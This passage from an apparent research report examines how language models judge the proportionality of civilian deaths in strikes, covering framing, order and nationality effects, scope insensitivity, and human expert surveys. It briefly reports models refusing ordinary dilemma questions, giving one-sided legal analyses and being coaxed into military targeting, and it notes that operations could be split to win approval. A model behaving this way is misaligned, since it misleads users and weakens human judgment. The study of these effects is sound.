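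A habit of this kind can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg checked an earlier study by Takemoto, in which the software put the option that saved more people under "Case 1" about three times out of four. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour saving more people. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options, nearly all the apparent preferences of Llama 2, an older model, reversed. A targeting study would have the same flaw if it listed "approve" first mainly in cases with few deaths.

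The models were much more reliable when one option killed people and the other killed nobody, so they could evidently follow the instructions. Their answers became unstable only when they had to weigh one harm against another.

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) used rewording to challenge the conclusion of an earlier published study. That study had found OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, more utilitarian than its other models, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. It used one prompt for each of two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path.

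The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich ran this wording and three others 100 times each. The table gives the percentage of yes replies. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are the models without reasoning.

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
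| Full description of the scenario | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| "Is it morally permissible?" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

With a full description, all four models pulled the lever almost every time, so reasoning had not made them more utilitarian on this problem. The earlier finding partly held on the footbridge problem. Again with a full description, o3-mini approved of pushing the man in 71 per cent of runs and o3 in 43 per cent, while the two models without reasoning never did.

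Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's 14 per cent yes rate to safety refusals triggered by a request for advice. Refusals and evasions made up 69 per cent of the replies, but they can't be the whole explanation, because only 45 per cent of the clear answers were yes. The version with a full description appears to have kept the request for advice, and GPT-4o answered it every time, so the missing description may have mattered more than the request.

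"Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are different questions, although Himmelreich treats them as equivalent. A commander may lawfully decline a proportionate strike, so a model could consistently judge a strike lawful and still advise against it. A test of the threshold should therefore use only the legal question.

GPT-4o did not approve of pushing the man off the footbridge under any of the four wordings. His death is the means of saving the five, which resembles a deliberate attack on civilians. The death on the trolley track is a side effect, like the civilian harm that the proportionality rule covers. For this model, at least, the wording changed its answers about the trade-off but not about the prohibition.

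GPT-4o's answers also drifted over time. On 5 March 2026 it answered yes to the original trolley prompt in 30 per cent of 1,000 runs, and nine days later in 14 per cent of 100, although OpenAI's interface showed the same model version. The drop is too large to be sampling variation. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters but can't confirm it. A researcher who tests two wordings a week apart could mistake such drift for a framing effect. Chupilkin reduced this risk in the experiment on alignment testing by shuffling the requests and sending them concurrently.

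The reasons models give also depend on whether they give them before or after deciding. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested this with 640 self-driving-car dilemmas in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* Reasons given before the decision tended to appeal to duties, such as protecting the vulnerable, while those given afterwards tended to appeal to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. If the same happens with strikes, a model's stated justification would be a poor guide to how it weighed the deaths.

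### Added context

A prompt can also add detail to a situation without changing what would happen in it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. Each dilemma had up to three expanded versions. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced the strangers with someone close to the decision-maker, such as family. Each model answered every version 60 times, with different question forms and the options in both orders, so that any tendency to favor an option because of its position would average out.

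Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On the approval curve from the earlier example, where *c* is 2, an increase from 50 to 60 per cent would raise a threshold of eight deaths to just under ten. The shift was about as large in models that usually followed the rules as in the others, so a model's caution in the plain version is not evidence that its answers are stable. The shifts were smaller in the newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic than in their predecessors, but larger in newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek.

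The survey of 132 people used 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw only one version of each. People's answers shifted most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), less when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the prompt spelled out the benefit (8.3). On average, the order was reversed for the models, whose answers shifted most when the prompt spelled out the benefit, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the exceptions.

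The models' pattern is easier to defend than the human one for a proportionality judgement. An attack's benefit is one side of the legal comparison, so stating it clearly can reasonably change an answer if the original wording was vague. The law gives no extra weight to a commander's relatives. But the dilemmas did not involve military advantage, and the added details always favoured breaking the rule. Describing the families above the rocket store might shift a model's answer in the other direction, but this experiment didn't test that.

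### Who attacks and who dies

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge the same act differently when the countries swap roles. They wrote 61 scenarios of apparent violations of international law and filled them with 32 pairs of countries. Half the pairs were in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The rest served as controls and were either fictional or had no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Seven models with downloadable weights classified the acts, rated their severity or argued for one side, producing 5,600 pairs of replies.

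In one scenario, set in 2028, Russia drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill one suspected militant. The bomb kills 106 Ukrainian civilians, 42 of them children. In an otherwise identical version, Ukraine drops the bomb and the dead are Russian. The model rates the severity of "these violations of international law" from 1 to 10.

This scenario can't reveal a proportionality threshold, because the question assumes that the attack was unlawful. The scenario also cites military experts who believed precision weapons or a ground operation could have achieved the objective with minimal civilian casualties, so the attack fails the duty to take precautions however valuable the target was. The 106 deaths are the actual toll, but proportionality is judged by the harm expected before the strike. A useful version of the scenario would omit the experts' statement, give a pre-strike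 estimate of civilian deaths, and vary that estimate until the model's verdict changed.

Abboud and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, score each pair of replies for unequal treatment on five criteria: loaded language, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. The total runs from 0 to 15. All seven models scored higher on the countries in conflict or tension than on the controls. The gap ranged from 0.5 points for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-122B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both Qwen models were especially uneven in scenarios involving China.

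Much of the difference between replies had nothing to do with nationality. As a baseline, Abboud and colleagues kept the countries in place and only added "Please" to the opening line. On the main scenarios, pairs of replies with and without "Please" averaged 2.54 points of unevenness, compared with 3.78 when the countries were swapped. A trivial rewording therefore produced about two-thirds of the measured unevenness, and the swap added the other 1.24 points. Sampling variation explains little of this, because almost all the replies were generated by always choosing the most probable word. However, the score counts differences in emphasis as well as verdict, and two long legal essays rarely match on every point.

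The severity ratings are closer to a judgment of the attack itself. They differed by an average of 0.37 points between the two versions for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.22 for the controls, so nationality added only about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. But the median rating was 10, which left little room for a difference. Nationality could have a much larger effect for an attack near the threshold, as we would expect from the approval curve.

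A pair of replies favoured a country if the model used gentler language about it when it attacked, or more sympathetic language when it was the victim. Among the pairs that favoured one side, 89 per cent favoured Israel over Iran, 86 per cent Ukraine over Russia, and 76 per cent the United States over China. For Israel and Palestine, two ways of determining the favoured side gave opposite results. Some of the lean came from Claude, which judged the replies. Hiding the country names from it in a subset of about 30 pairs reduced Israel's share from 87 to 64 per cent. With invented countries, 76 per cent of the one-sided pairs favoured Aurelia over Ferrum, perhaps because of how the names sound, so researchers who use fictional countries should swap those as well.

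Some models disputed the facts for only one side. In 22 per cent of the main pairs, Qwen3.5-122B accepted the scenario's premise in one version but rejected it in the other, objecting, for example, that the events had not happened or that one party was not a country. Leaving out every pair with a rejected premise lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.27, not far above its 2.85 on the controls. Telling the model to assume all the stated facts were accurate also lowered the score, by about a point.

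A model may give a legal analysis of one side's attack but dispute the premise when the other side is the attacker. Abboud and colleagues suggest that such a model finds only one version plausible, which would make its objection a claim about facts rather than a preference for one country. The user still gets a legal analysis for only one side. A targeting study that dropped the disputed cases would hide this difference, just as dropping refusals would hide differences in refusal.

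The small effect of region in Drinkall's simulated wars doesn't show how models would treat real countries, because the countries there were fictional.

### Question format and language

Samway and colleagues studied limits on human rights and found that some models endorsed restrictions to a different degree when answering in a paragraph than on a 1-to-5 scale. For Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2, the answers in the two formats differed most in English. Scoring the paragraphs can create part of such a gap. Two people who scored the same 100 paragraphs agreed exactly on 56 and were within one point on 95, so a small gap on a single scenario is weak evidence that the format changed the model's answer.

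The scale also omits the conditions a model attaches to its approval, since a score of 4 means only that the model endorses the action under certain conditions. "Approve if the residents get a warning" describes a different attack, with fewer expected deaths. A researcher who records it as approval of the original attack would set the model's threshold for civilian deaths too high.

Language had a larger effect on some models. Samway and colleagues used Google Translate to put their scenarios into seven languages, and most models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Translation errors may explain some of the difference, though translating the scenarios back into English gave similar texts.

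In decisions about nuclear war, by contrast, models were more restrained in languages other than English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet never recommended a launch in French or Japanese when its side was already dominant. In French, 80 per cent of its runs described the launch as disproportionate or superfluous, while in Japanese half cited the human cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a launch in 13 per cent of its Japanese runs and otherwise argued that conventional forces were enough. Under the law of war, that argument is closer to an objection about necessity or precaution than to the proportionality judgement the paper calls it, because it points to another way of reaching the goal and doesn't weigh the deaths. Identical verdicts in different languages may therefore rest on different rules, only one of which may depend on the death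 toll.

### The described setting

A planner could present the rocket store as a legal question, a role-play or a problem of allocating bombs. The clearest experiment on such changes involves money. Cook and colleagues tested models on a game in which one player offers another a share of a sum. The second player can accept or reject the offer, but the first keeps everything if it is rejected, so a purely selfish first player would offer nothing. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1 per cent when it advised the first player, but offered about 46 per cent when it played that role itself.

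That may be consistent, because an adviser has a duty to the client and a player is free to be generous. The effect of changing the pronoun is harder to justify. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 16 per cent when the prompt addressed it as "you", and about 44 per cent when the prompt described Player A in the third person and then assigned the model that role. In the currency-trading version of the game, both Llama 4 models offered nothing.

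The roles have close military equivalents, although dividing money is very different from bombing a building. A legal adviser and a commander have different jobs, and the commander can turn down a lawful strike for policy reasons. But if both get the same estimates and are asked whether the expected harm is excessive, their roles give them no reason to answer differently. A model whose threshold depended on which role it played would show a framing effect.

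A role can also come with an instruction to take a side. Samway and colleagues told models to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the two roles moved the average endorsement of restrictions by 3.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemma 3 27B, one of the models least willing to endorse restrictions by default, came close to 5 in the government role, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4. The models were following instructions, so this shift doesn't show that they are inconsistent. But a threshold measured without such an instruction may not hold once a military customer adds one. In tests that Terrill described in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026), the evaluation company Vals AI found that a task's stated purpose can determine whether a model engages with military targeting at all.

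## Whether answers respond to the number of people harmed

A model could pass every test of wording, order and nationality because the death toll has no effect on its answers. Its answers would then be stable without reflecting any trade-off. GPT-4o-mini may partly have this problem. In Chupilkin's first experiment, raising civilian deaths from at most 5,000 to at least 10,000 lowered its readiness for war by only 5.7 points out of 100.

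*Scope insensitivity* means that answers barely change even when the number of people affected changes greatly. To test for it, a researcher could describe the strike on the rocket store with 5, 50 and 500 expected deaths and check whether approval falls. A weak response can also come from *diminishing sensitivity*, where each further death still lowers approval, but by less than the one before. A model shows this pattern if going from 10 to 20 deaths lowers its approval as much as going from 100 to 200.

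A model may also apply a fixed limit, such as never accepting more than 20 deaths. Its approval would be flat below the limit and flat above it, so researchers who tested only 50, 500 and 5,000 deaths would mistake the rule for insensitivity to the number killed. Absolute prohibitions have a similar effect. In *CORDA* (2026), a set of moral dilemmas, all ten models pulled the lever in the trolley problem in more than 90 per cent of runs, but most refused to let a surgeon kill one healthy patient to save five others. Both cases trade one life for five, so the refusals come from a rule about how the one person dies. In targeting, the ban on deliberately attacking civilians would have this effect.

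Ratings sometimes cannot rise with the death toll because they are already at the top of the scale. The median severity rating in *Poli-Bias*, for example, was 10 out of 10.

### The elasticity of accepted deaths

Suppose a model accepts up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike that saves 10 soldiers, and up to 25 in a strike that saves 1,000. The *elasticity* measures how fast the accepted deaths rise with the benefit:

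elasticity = change in ln(accepted deaths) / change in ln(benefit)

= ln(25/20) / ln(1,000/10) = 0.223 / 4.605 ≈ 0.05

If the elasticity is 1, the exchange rate is constant, so saving twice as many soldiers justifies twice as many civilian deaths. At 0.05, saving twice as many justifies only about 3 per cent more. The model accepts 20 civilian deaths to save 10 soldiers but only 25 to save 1,000, so its exchange rate falls from 2 deaths per soldier to 0.025. The additional 990 soldiers justify only five more deaths, about one for every 200 soldiers. An elasticity somewhat below 1 can be reasonable, as it was for the rocket store (0.58), because the enemy might never have fired the last rockets. It is hard to think of a similar reason for valuing the eleventh soldier so much less than the tenth.

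In the approval curve, the elasticity is *b*/*c*, the response to the benefit divided by the response to deaths. An elasticity near zero can mean that the model barely responds to the number of soldiers, or that it has a fixed limit of a little over 20 deaths. If the model barely responds to deaths, *c* is small and the elasticity is very large, because only an enormous rise in deaths would offset a small gain. A study should therefore report both the elasticity and how steeply approval falls with deaths.

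### The oiled birds and the adding-up test

Scope insensitivity became well known through surveys that economists use to value things that aren't bought and sold, such as clean rivers. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked visitors to American shopping malls how much their households would pay to stop migratory birds dying in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the average answer by a tenth, an elasticity of about 0.02.

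The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people picture a single bird soaked in oil, and that the number of birds hardly affects how they feel. Alternatively, people may have a rough sum in mind for any good cause and treat it as a fixed limit.

The survey was contentious from the start. Exxon, which faced claims over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, had paid for the research and stood to gain if such surveys could not measure environmental damage. Defenders of the method pointed out that the questionnaire also described the three numbers of birds as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the population. A respondent who thought in percentages would have seen three tiny quantities. Many later surveys did find that people would pay more for a larger benefit. In 1993 a US government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow listed an adequate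 response to scope, meaning the size of the benefit, among its conditions for relying on a survey.

Critics of the method, including the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, proposed a stricter check, the *adding-up test*, for how much more people should pay. The amount people would pay for one part of a good, plus the amount they would pay for the rest once they had the first part, should equal the amount they would pay for the whole.

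For air strikes, the test compares ten small strikes with one large strike that has the same totals. The invented model with an elasticity of 0.05 would accept about 22 civilian deaths to save 100 soldiers. It would therefore approve each of ten strikes that save 100 soldiers and kill 20 civilians, for a total of 1,000 soldiers saved and 200 civilians killed. But it would reject a single strike with those totals, because its limit for saving 1,000 soldiers is 25 civilian deaths. A model with a constant exchange rate would approve both plans or reject both.

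The test is fair only if the small strikes are independent. Gillard's anti-aircraft sites would not qualify, because destroying the last one is worth more once the others have been destroyed. Each prompt should also state that the earlier strikes have taken place and give their death tolls, because otherwise the researcher is asking about one small strike ten times.

A failure would matter in practice because the proportionality rule applies to single attacks. A planner who wanted approval for a large operation could divide it into small ones and submit them separately. A limit on the total, like the Israeli military's short-lived cap of 500 civilians put at risk per day, would prevent this, but a model that is given one strike at a time can't apply such a limit.

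### Civilian deaths and public support for air strikes

Surveys about war are closer to the proportionality rule than surveys about birds. In *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action*, Johns and Davies (2019) described possible military action to American and British adults in 2010 and varied the number of civilian deaths. In most of the experiments, respondents rated their support from 0 to 6. These ratings measure support for an attack, whereas the legal test is whether the harm is excessive.

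In one experiment, the target was an Iranian nuclear facility and an expert expected 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 civilian deaths. In both countries, support dropped between 50 and 500 deaths and again between 5,000 and 50,000, but hardly changed between 500 and 5,000. Johns and Davies suggest that people sort death tolls into low, medium and high. The public would have seemed insensitive to scope if they had compared only 500 deaths with 5,000, and sensitive if they had compared only 5,000 with 50,000.

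Another experiment, with about 2,600 British respondents, used ten death tolls from 5 to 5,000. Some respondents read that the dead would be British troops, and others that they would be foreign civilians. Each step up the list lowered support by about 0.09 points for troops and 0.05 for civilians, although the evidence for a difference between the two was weak. Going from 5 civilian deaths to 5,000 would lower support by less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 6. The limits of the scale don't explain this small effect, because the answers followed roughly a bell curve and did not cluster at either end.

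The Iranian experiment also varied the benefit, with the strikes expected to delay the nuclear programme by either one year or ten. The number of deaths had about the same effect on support in both cases. Johns and Davies conclude that people do not tolerate more deaths when the mission would achieve more, but this does not follow. If a longer delay raises support at every death toll, it also raises the death toll at which support falls to any given level. The approval curve likewise has separate terms for advantage and deaths, and its threshold still rises with advantage. The elasticity depends on the sizes of the two effects, not on whether one changes the other. Johns and Davies also report that the death toll seemed to matter more than the delay, but they varied the deaths by a factor of 1,000 and the delay by a factor of ten. On a logarithmic curve, this would rule out only elasticities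 above 3.

Whether people seem sensitive to the number of deaths can also depend on the question they are asked. When a mock newspaper report of a British air strike put the deaths at 100 instead of 10, readers rated the strike 0.33 points less justified, but their ratings of their own discomfort hardly changed. Readers were more uncomfortable when the victim described was a 35-year-old woman than when it was a man of the same age, but they were no less inclined to think the strike justified. Asking a model how troubling an attack is may therefore not measure whether it judges the harm excessive.

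Language models could have learned insensitivity to large numbers of victims from their training text. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on how charts convey suffering, reviews research on *psychic numbing*, the weakening of empathy as the number of victims grows. The effect also appears in news articles and social media posts about tragedies, and models learn from a great deal of both.

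### Scope tests on language models

None of the scope tests found for language models uses proportionality cases. In the most careful one, *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models an existing survey about cleaning up American rivers. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-up that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax for five years. Alexander and Kling varied the household's income, the improvement in water quality and the area, and collected 16,200 votes. They took the value of a clean-up to be the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes, which is much like a threshold for deaths.

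One area was the household's own watershed, and another was a region about 25 times larger that contained it. Cleaning up the larger region should therefore be worth at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave the larger region the lower value in five of eight comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score.

Passing required only that the value did not fall. The table uses Alexander and Kling's estimates for a household income of $75,000, which they obtained by fitting a logistic curve to the votes. The human figures come from the original survey. The elasticity is the change in ln(value) divided by ln(25) and does not appear in Alexander and Kling's paper.

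| Adviser or respondents | Improvement | Own watershed | Whole region | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One level everywhere | $1,155 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Worst areas only | $1,220 | $1,058 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | One level everywhere | $1,623 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Worst areas only | $1,184 | $1,747 | 0.12 |
| People | One level everywhere | $316 | $300 | −0.02 |
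| People | Worst areas only | $217 | $207 | −0.01 |

The two best models responded barely more to the size of the area than the people who answered the original survey, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 5 could be due to chance. These low elasticities are not necessarily errors, because a household may reasonably care most about the river it lives beside. That reason does not apply to civilians killed in an air strike, who are all about the same distance away.

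In the first round of the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year, so its answers could not show whether it valued one clean-up more than another. Raising the highest tax might not have fixed this. When Alexander and Kling asked it directly for the most a household should pay, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650, less than the $3,000 it had accepted, although the household in that version had a higher income. They did not swap the order of "yes" and "no", and a habit of answering yes could explain why every vote was the same. The same doubt would apply to a targeting study in which a model approves every strike up to the highest death toll.

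*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine dilemmas in which acting saves some people and kills others. The ratios ranged from one life saved for every ten lost to ten saved for every one lost. Given a written description, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10 per cent of the time at the worst ratio and 60 per cent at the best. When the same dilemma came as a picture containing the text, it chose to act between 30 and 35 per cent of the time at every ratio. Measured by the approval curve, its response to the ratio became more than ten times weaker. LLaVA 34B acted almost every time in the picture version, whatever the ratio.

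The models could read the text in the pictures, so an inability to see the numbers does not explain this result. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two Qwen models were more consistent between the two versions. All six models have newer successors, and the pictures looked like scenes from a simple video game. Still, a threshold measured with written scenarios may not apply when a model is analyzing drone footage. This is a concern for targeting, where the Pentagon has used machine vision since 2021, according to Shoker and Dorsey.

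Even the written results combine two kinds of case. In some versions of each dilemma, the victims' deaths were the means of saving the others. In other versions they were a side effect, and only these resemble proportionality judgments. A model that always refused the first kind and counted lives in the second would have a flatter average curve than one that counted lives in both.

A flat result can also mean that the numbers tested were too low. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked seven models which of two sinking boats to save, one carrying people and the other dogs or pigs. The models nearly always chose to save one human, even when the other boat held 100 animals. They could be treating human life as an absolute priority or valuing one human at, say, 1,000 dogs, and either would produce this result. Indifference to animals is an unlikely explanation,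 because in a separate set of dilemmas none of the models preferred a human to a chimpanzee described as having the same mental abilities.

A proportionality study would have the same problem if it tested no more than 100 deaths when the model's threshold for a very valuable target was 400. The researcher should keep raising the death toll until approval falls below half, or report that the threshold lies above the highest number tested.

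### What a logarithmic curve assumes

The curve that a researcher fits to the answers can hide scope insensitivity. Mazeika and colleagues use a logarithmic curve, which gives every tenfold increase in the number of people the same effect. Their method therefore assumes diminishing sensitivity and cannot establish it.

A logarithmic form doesn't determine the elasticity either. If soldiers saved and civilians killed both follow logarithmic curves, the elasticity is the slope for soldiers divided by the slope for civilians, so it is 1 when the slopes are equal and 0.05 when the slope for soldiers is a twentieth of the slope for civilians. This ratio can show that the response is weak on average, but not that it stops beyond some number.

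A hypothetical model might distinguish only between fewer than 100 deaths and more than 100, giving a utility of 0 to 1 or 10 deaths and −2 to 1,000 or 10,000. The best-fitting logarithmic curve falls by 0.6 with every tenfold increase in deaths, although the model rates 10,000 deaths no worse than 1,000. The mean squared error of this fit is 0.1. Mazeika and colleagues drop any good with an error above 0.05, so their procedure would discard this model's answers about deaths, including the evidence that it ignores differences in number on either side of 100.

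The approval curve has the same weakness, because it also uses the logarithm of deaths. Estimating approval separately at each death toll before fitting any curve would fix this. Johns and Davies did something similar. They first assumed that every step in their list of ten death tolls had the same effect. When they estimated support separately for groups of neighbouring tolls, they found that civilian deaths began to reduce support only above about 100, and that support then declined slowly.

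## How officers, experts and the public answer

A model with an unstable threshold might still be as consistent as the people it advises. Testing this requires asking people the legal question, which is whether the civilian harm would be excessive. The public surveys described so far measured support for an attack instead. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) put the legal question to 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 US residents. A Hebrew report on the same experiment, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *על הקושי לקבוע מהי פגיעה מידתית באזרחים בעת לחימה*, contains the full scenarios and statistical tables.

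### A headquarters and an air base

Each participant judged two attacks in the same imaginary war. Country B has invaded Country A without justification to annex a large part of it, and two weeks of fighting have killed many soldiers and civilians on both sides. In one scenario, Country A can bomb B's general headquarters, which would considerably weaken B's ability to run the war. In the other, it can bomb a relatively small air base, which would reduce B's air attacks in the area, but B has two other bases. Both targets are next to a densely populated area, and the chance to strike will probably be gone tomorrow. The researchers stipulated that no less harmful attack would bring the same advantage, which rules out the objection that Country A should choose such an attack as a precaution.

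Participants first said whether the target was a legitimate military one, leaving civilian harm aside, and only those who said yes continued. They then chose one of four answers: permit the attack only if it endangered no civilians, permit it at almost any cost in civilian lives, name the highest acceptable number of civilian deaths, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer.

The researchers also varied three things that should not affect the limit. Some participants read about the headquarters first and others about the air base. Some read that the army expected about 30 civilian deaths, which served as an anchor. Others read that the attack had already happened and had killed 30 civilians. Every printed past-tense version includes the 30 deaths, so there were three versions (future without a number, future with 30, past with 30). Each came in two orders, which matches the experiment's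 six groups.

Statman and colleagues judged reliability by three criteria. People in the same group should roughly agree, their limits should change with the value of the target, and irrelevant features should not affect those limits.

### How far apart the answers were

Nearly all the officers accepted the targets as legitimate (97 per cent for the headquarters and 95 per cent for the air base), as did about 90 per cent of the academics, compared with 74 and 70 per cent of the public. Officers and academics tended to avoid the two extreme answers, no deaths and almost any number, whereas the public divided fairly evenly among those two and a specific number. Statman and colleagues take this as a sign that the two professional groups understood the rule in the abstract.

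The table covers only the people who named a number. The middle half is the range left after removing the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

| Group | Headquarters: median limit (middle half) | People | Air base: median limit (middle half) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 66 | 50 (15–100) | 69 |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 99 | 50 (20–100) | 99 |
| US public | 47.5 (10–100) | 196 | 40 (12–100) | 160 |

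If the strike on the headquarters would kill 100 civilians, at least half of these officers would call that excessive, and at least a quarter would accept 200 deaths. The academics disagreed with one another even more. Whether they worked in law, philosophy or political science made no real difference, and officers with combat experience answered much like those without it.

Only a minority of each group named a limit for the headquarters: 66 of the 289 academics, 99 of the 234 officers and about a fifth of the public. The medians are much safer to use than the means, which a few extreme answers appear to have inflated. The officers' mean limits were 11,448 deaths for the headquarters and 30,888 for the air base, and the standard deviations suggest that a single answer of about one million inflated the first mean and one of about three million inflated the second.

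Sulitzeanu-Kenan had hoped that experts would supply the exchange rate between military value and permitted deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. In a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, three of the researchers drew philosophical conclusions from the disagreement.

However, participants could set very different limits while applying the same exchange rate. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who comments on the findings in the Hebrew report, attributes the range of limits to the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions and different estimates of what each attack would achieve. The scenarios describe the military advantage only in words. If one academic thinks destroying the headquarters would shorten the war by a day and another thinks a week, the same rate of 30 deaths per day gives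 limits of 30 and 210. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants were not asked how valuable they thought each target was.

### Why the officers' median did not move

Statman and colleagues divided each person's limit for the headquarters by the same person's limit for the air base. The average ratio was clearly above 1 for officers and academics, but not for the public. Officers therefore seem to have considered what the attack would achieve, even though their median limit was 50 deaths for both targets.

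An invented group of five officers shows how both results can be true:

| Officer | Air base | Headquarters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| D | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
| E | 300 | 600 | 2.0 |

Three of the five invented officers accept more deaths for the headquarters, and the average ratio is 1.5. The median doesn't change because it is officer C's answer, and C gives the same number both times. The middle half of the invented group's answers also covers the same range as the real officers' answers in each case. Among the real officers, the top of that range doubled from 100 to 200 deaths while the median stayed at 50.

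The two medians also come from partly different groups of officers. In all, 123 officers gave 198 numbers, so 75 named a limit for both targets, 24 only for the headquarters, and 24 only for the other target. If the officers who named a limit only for the headquarters were unusually strict, they would have lowered its median.

Averaging ratios slightly overstates sensitivity. If one officer doubles the limit and another halves it, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two changes cancel out. The Hebrew report also contains a regression that avoids this problem. It estimates a *hazard ratio*, which compares how likely people are to stop at each death toll, given that they have accepted every lower one. A ratio below 1 means that they stop later and so accept more deaths. For the headquarters compared with the air base, the ratio was 0.47 for academics and 0.65 for officers,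 both well beyond what chance would produce. For the public it was 0.88, which could easily be due to chance.

In an earlier study, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) asked 331 lawyers and legal academics to judge targeted killings of suspected terrorists. These experts' judgements of proportionality also responded to legally relevant facts. So experts can agree that a more valuable target justifies more harm and still disagree by a factor of ten about how much. A study of language models could miss the same pattern if it reported only the median across models, so it should compare each model's limits for the two targets.

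### Anchors, tense and order

Statman and colleagues conclude that irrelevant features swayed the academics and the public but not the officers. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The table gives the hazard ratios from the Hebrew report, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated here from its standard errors. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio above 1 means people accepted fewer deaths.

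| Feature | Academics | Officers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the number 30 | 1.61 (0.85–3.04) | 0.97 (0.52–1.79) | 1.49 (0.89–2.49) |
| Attack in the past | 0.57 (0.29–1.13) | 0.89 (0.51–1.56) | 0.68 (0.43–1.08) |
| Headquarters first | 0.62 (0.36–1.06) | 1.23 (0.77–1.98) | 1.02 (0.68–1.52) |

All nine intervals include 1. The report marks only two effects as significant, the order effect for academics and the tense effect for the public. Both are significant only at the 10% level, a loose threshold that one in ten tests would pass by chance if there were no effect. The report doesn't mark the anchor effect as significant for any group, although its text says the anchor affected academics and the public.

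The estimated effect of the anchor is in the expected direction, since academics who saw the number 30, well below the typical answer of 125, named lower limits. The tense effect also looks plausible. Academics and the public allowed more deaths when the attack was described as already over, a difference that has no basis in law.

The officers' resistance to bias is equally uncertain. Their interval for the anchor runs from 0.52 to 1.79, which includes an effect as large as the one estimated for academics. Their answers may also have had less room to shift, since their median was already close to 30. Any effects were too small to detect with this many people, so the experiment does not establish that officers are steadier than academics.

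### Nationality and the limit

Nationality made a much clearer difference to how widely the limits varied. For the headquarters, the middle half of the limits spanned 950 deaths among American officers and 83 among Israeli officers. It spanned 935 among American academics and 115 among academics from other countries.

Statman and colleagues also divide these widths by the medians, which gives 5.43 for the American officers and 1.15 for the non-American academics. Dividing the widths by these ratios gives median limits of about 175 deaths for the American officers and 100 for the academics. The median for all the officers was 50, so the Israeli officers' median can't have been higher than 50. In the regression, the hazard ratio for American officers compared with Israeli ones was 0.24. This means that among officers who had not yet reached a limit, an American was about a quarter as likely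 as an Israeli to stop at any given death toll.

The American median of 175 is nearly six times the American limit of 30 for strikes in Iraq in 2003, but the two figures measure different things, and an enemy's general headquarters is an unusually valuable target.

Statman and colleagues suggest that Americans disagreed more because they named larger numbers, and people distinguish large numbers less finely. This can explain only part of the disagreement. If the spread grew in proportion to the numbers, dividing it by the median would give about the same result for everyone, but the results range from 1.15 to 5.43.

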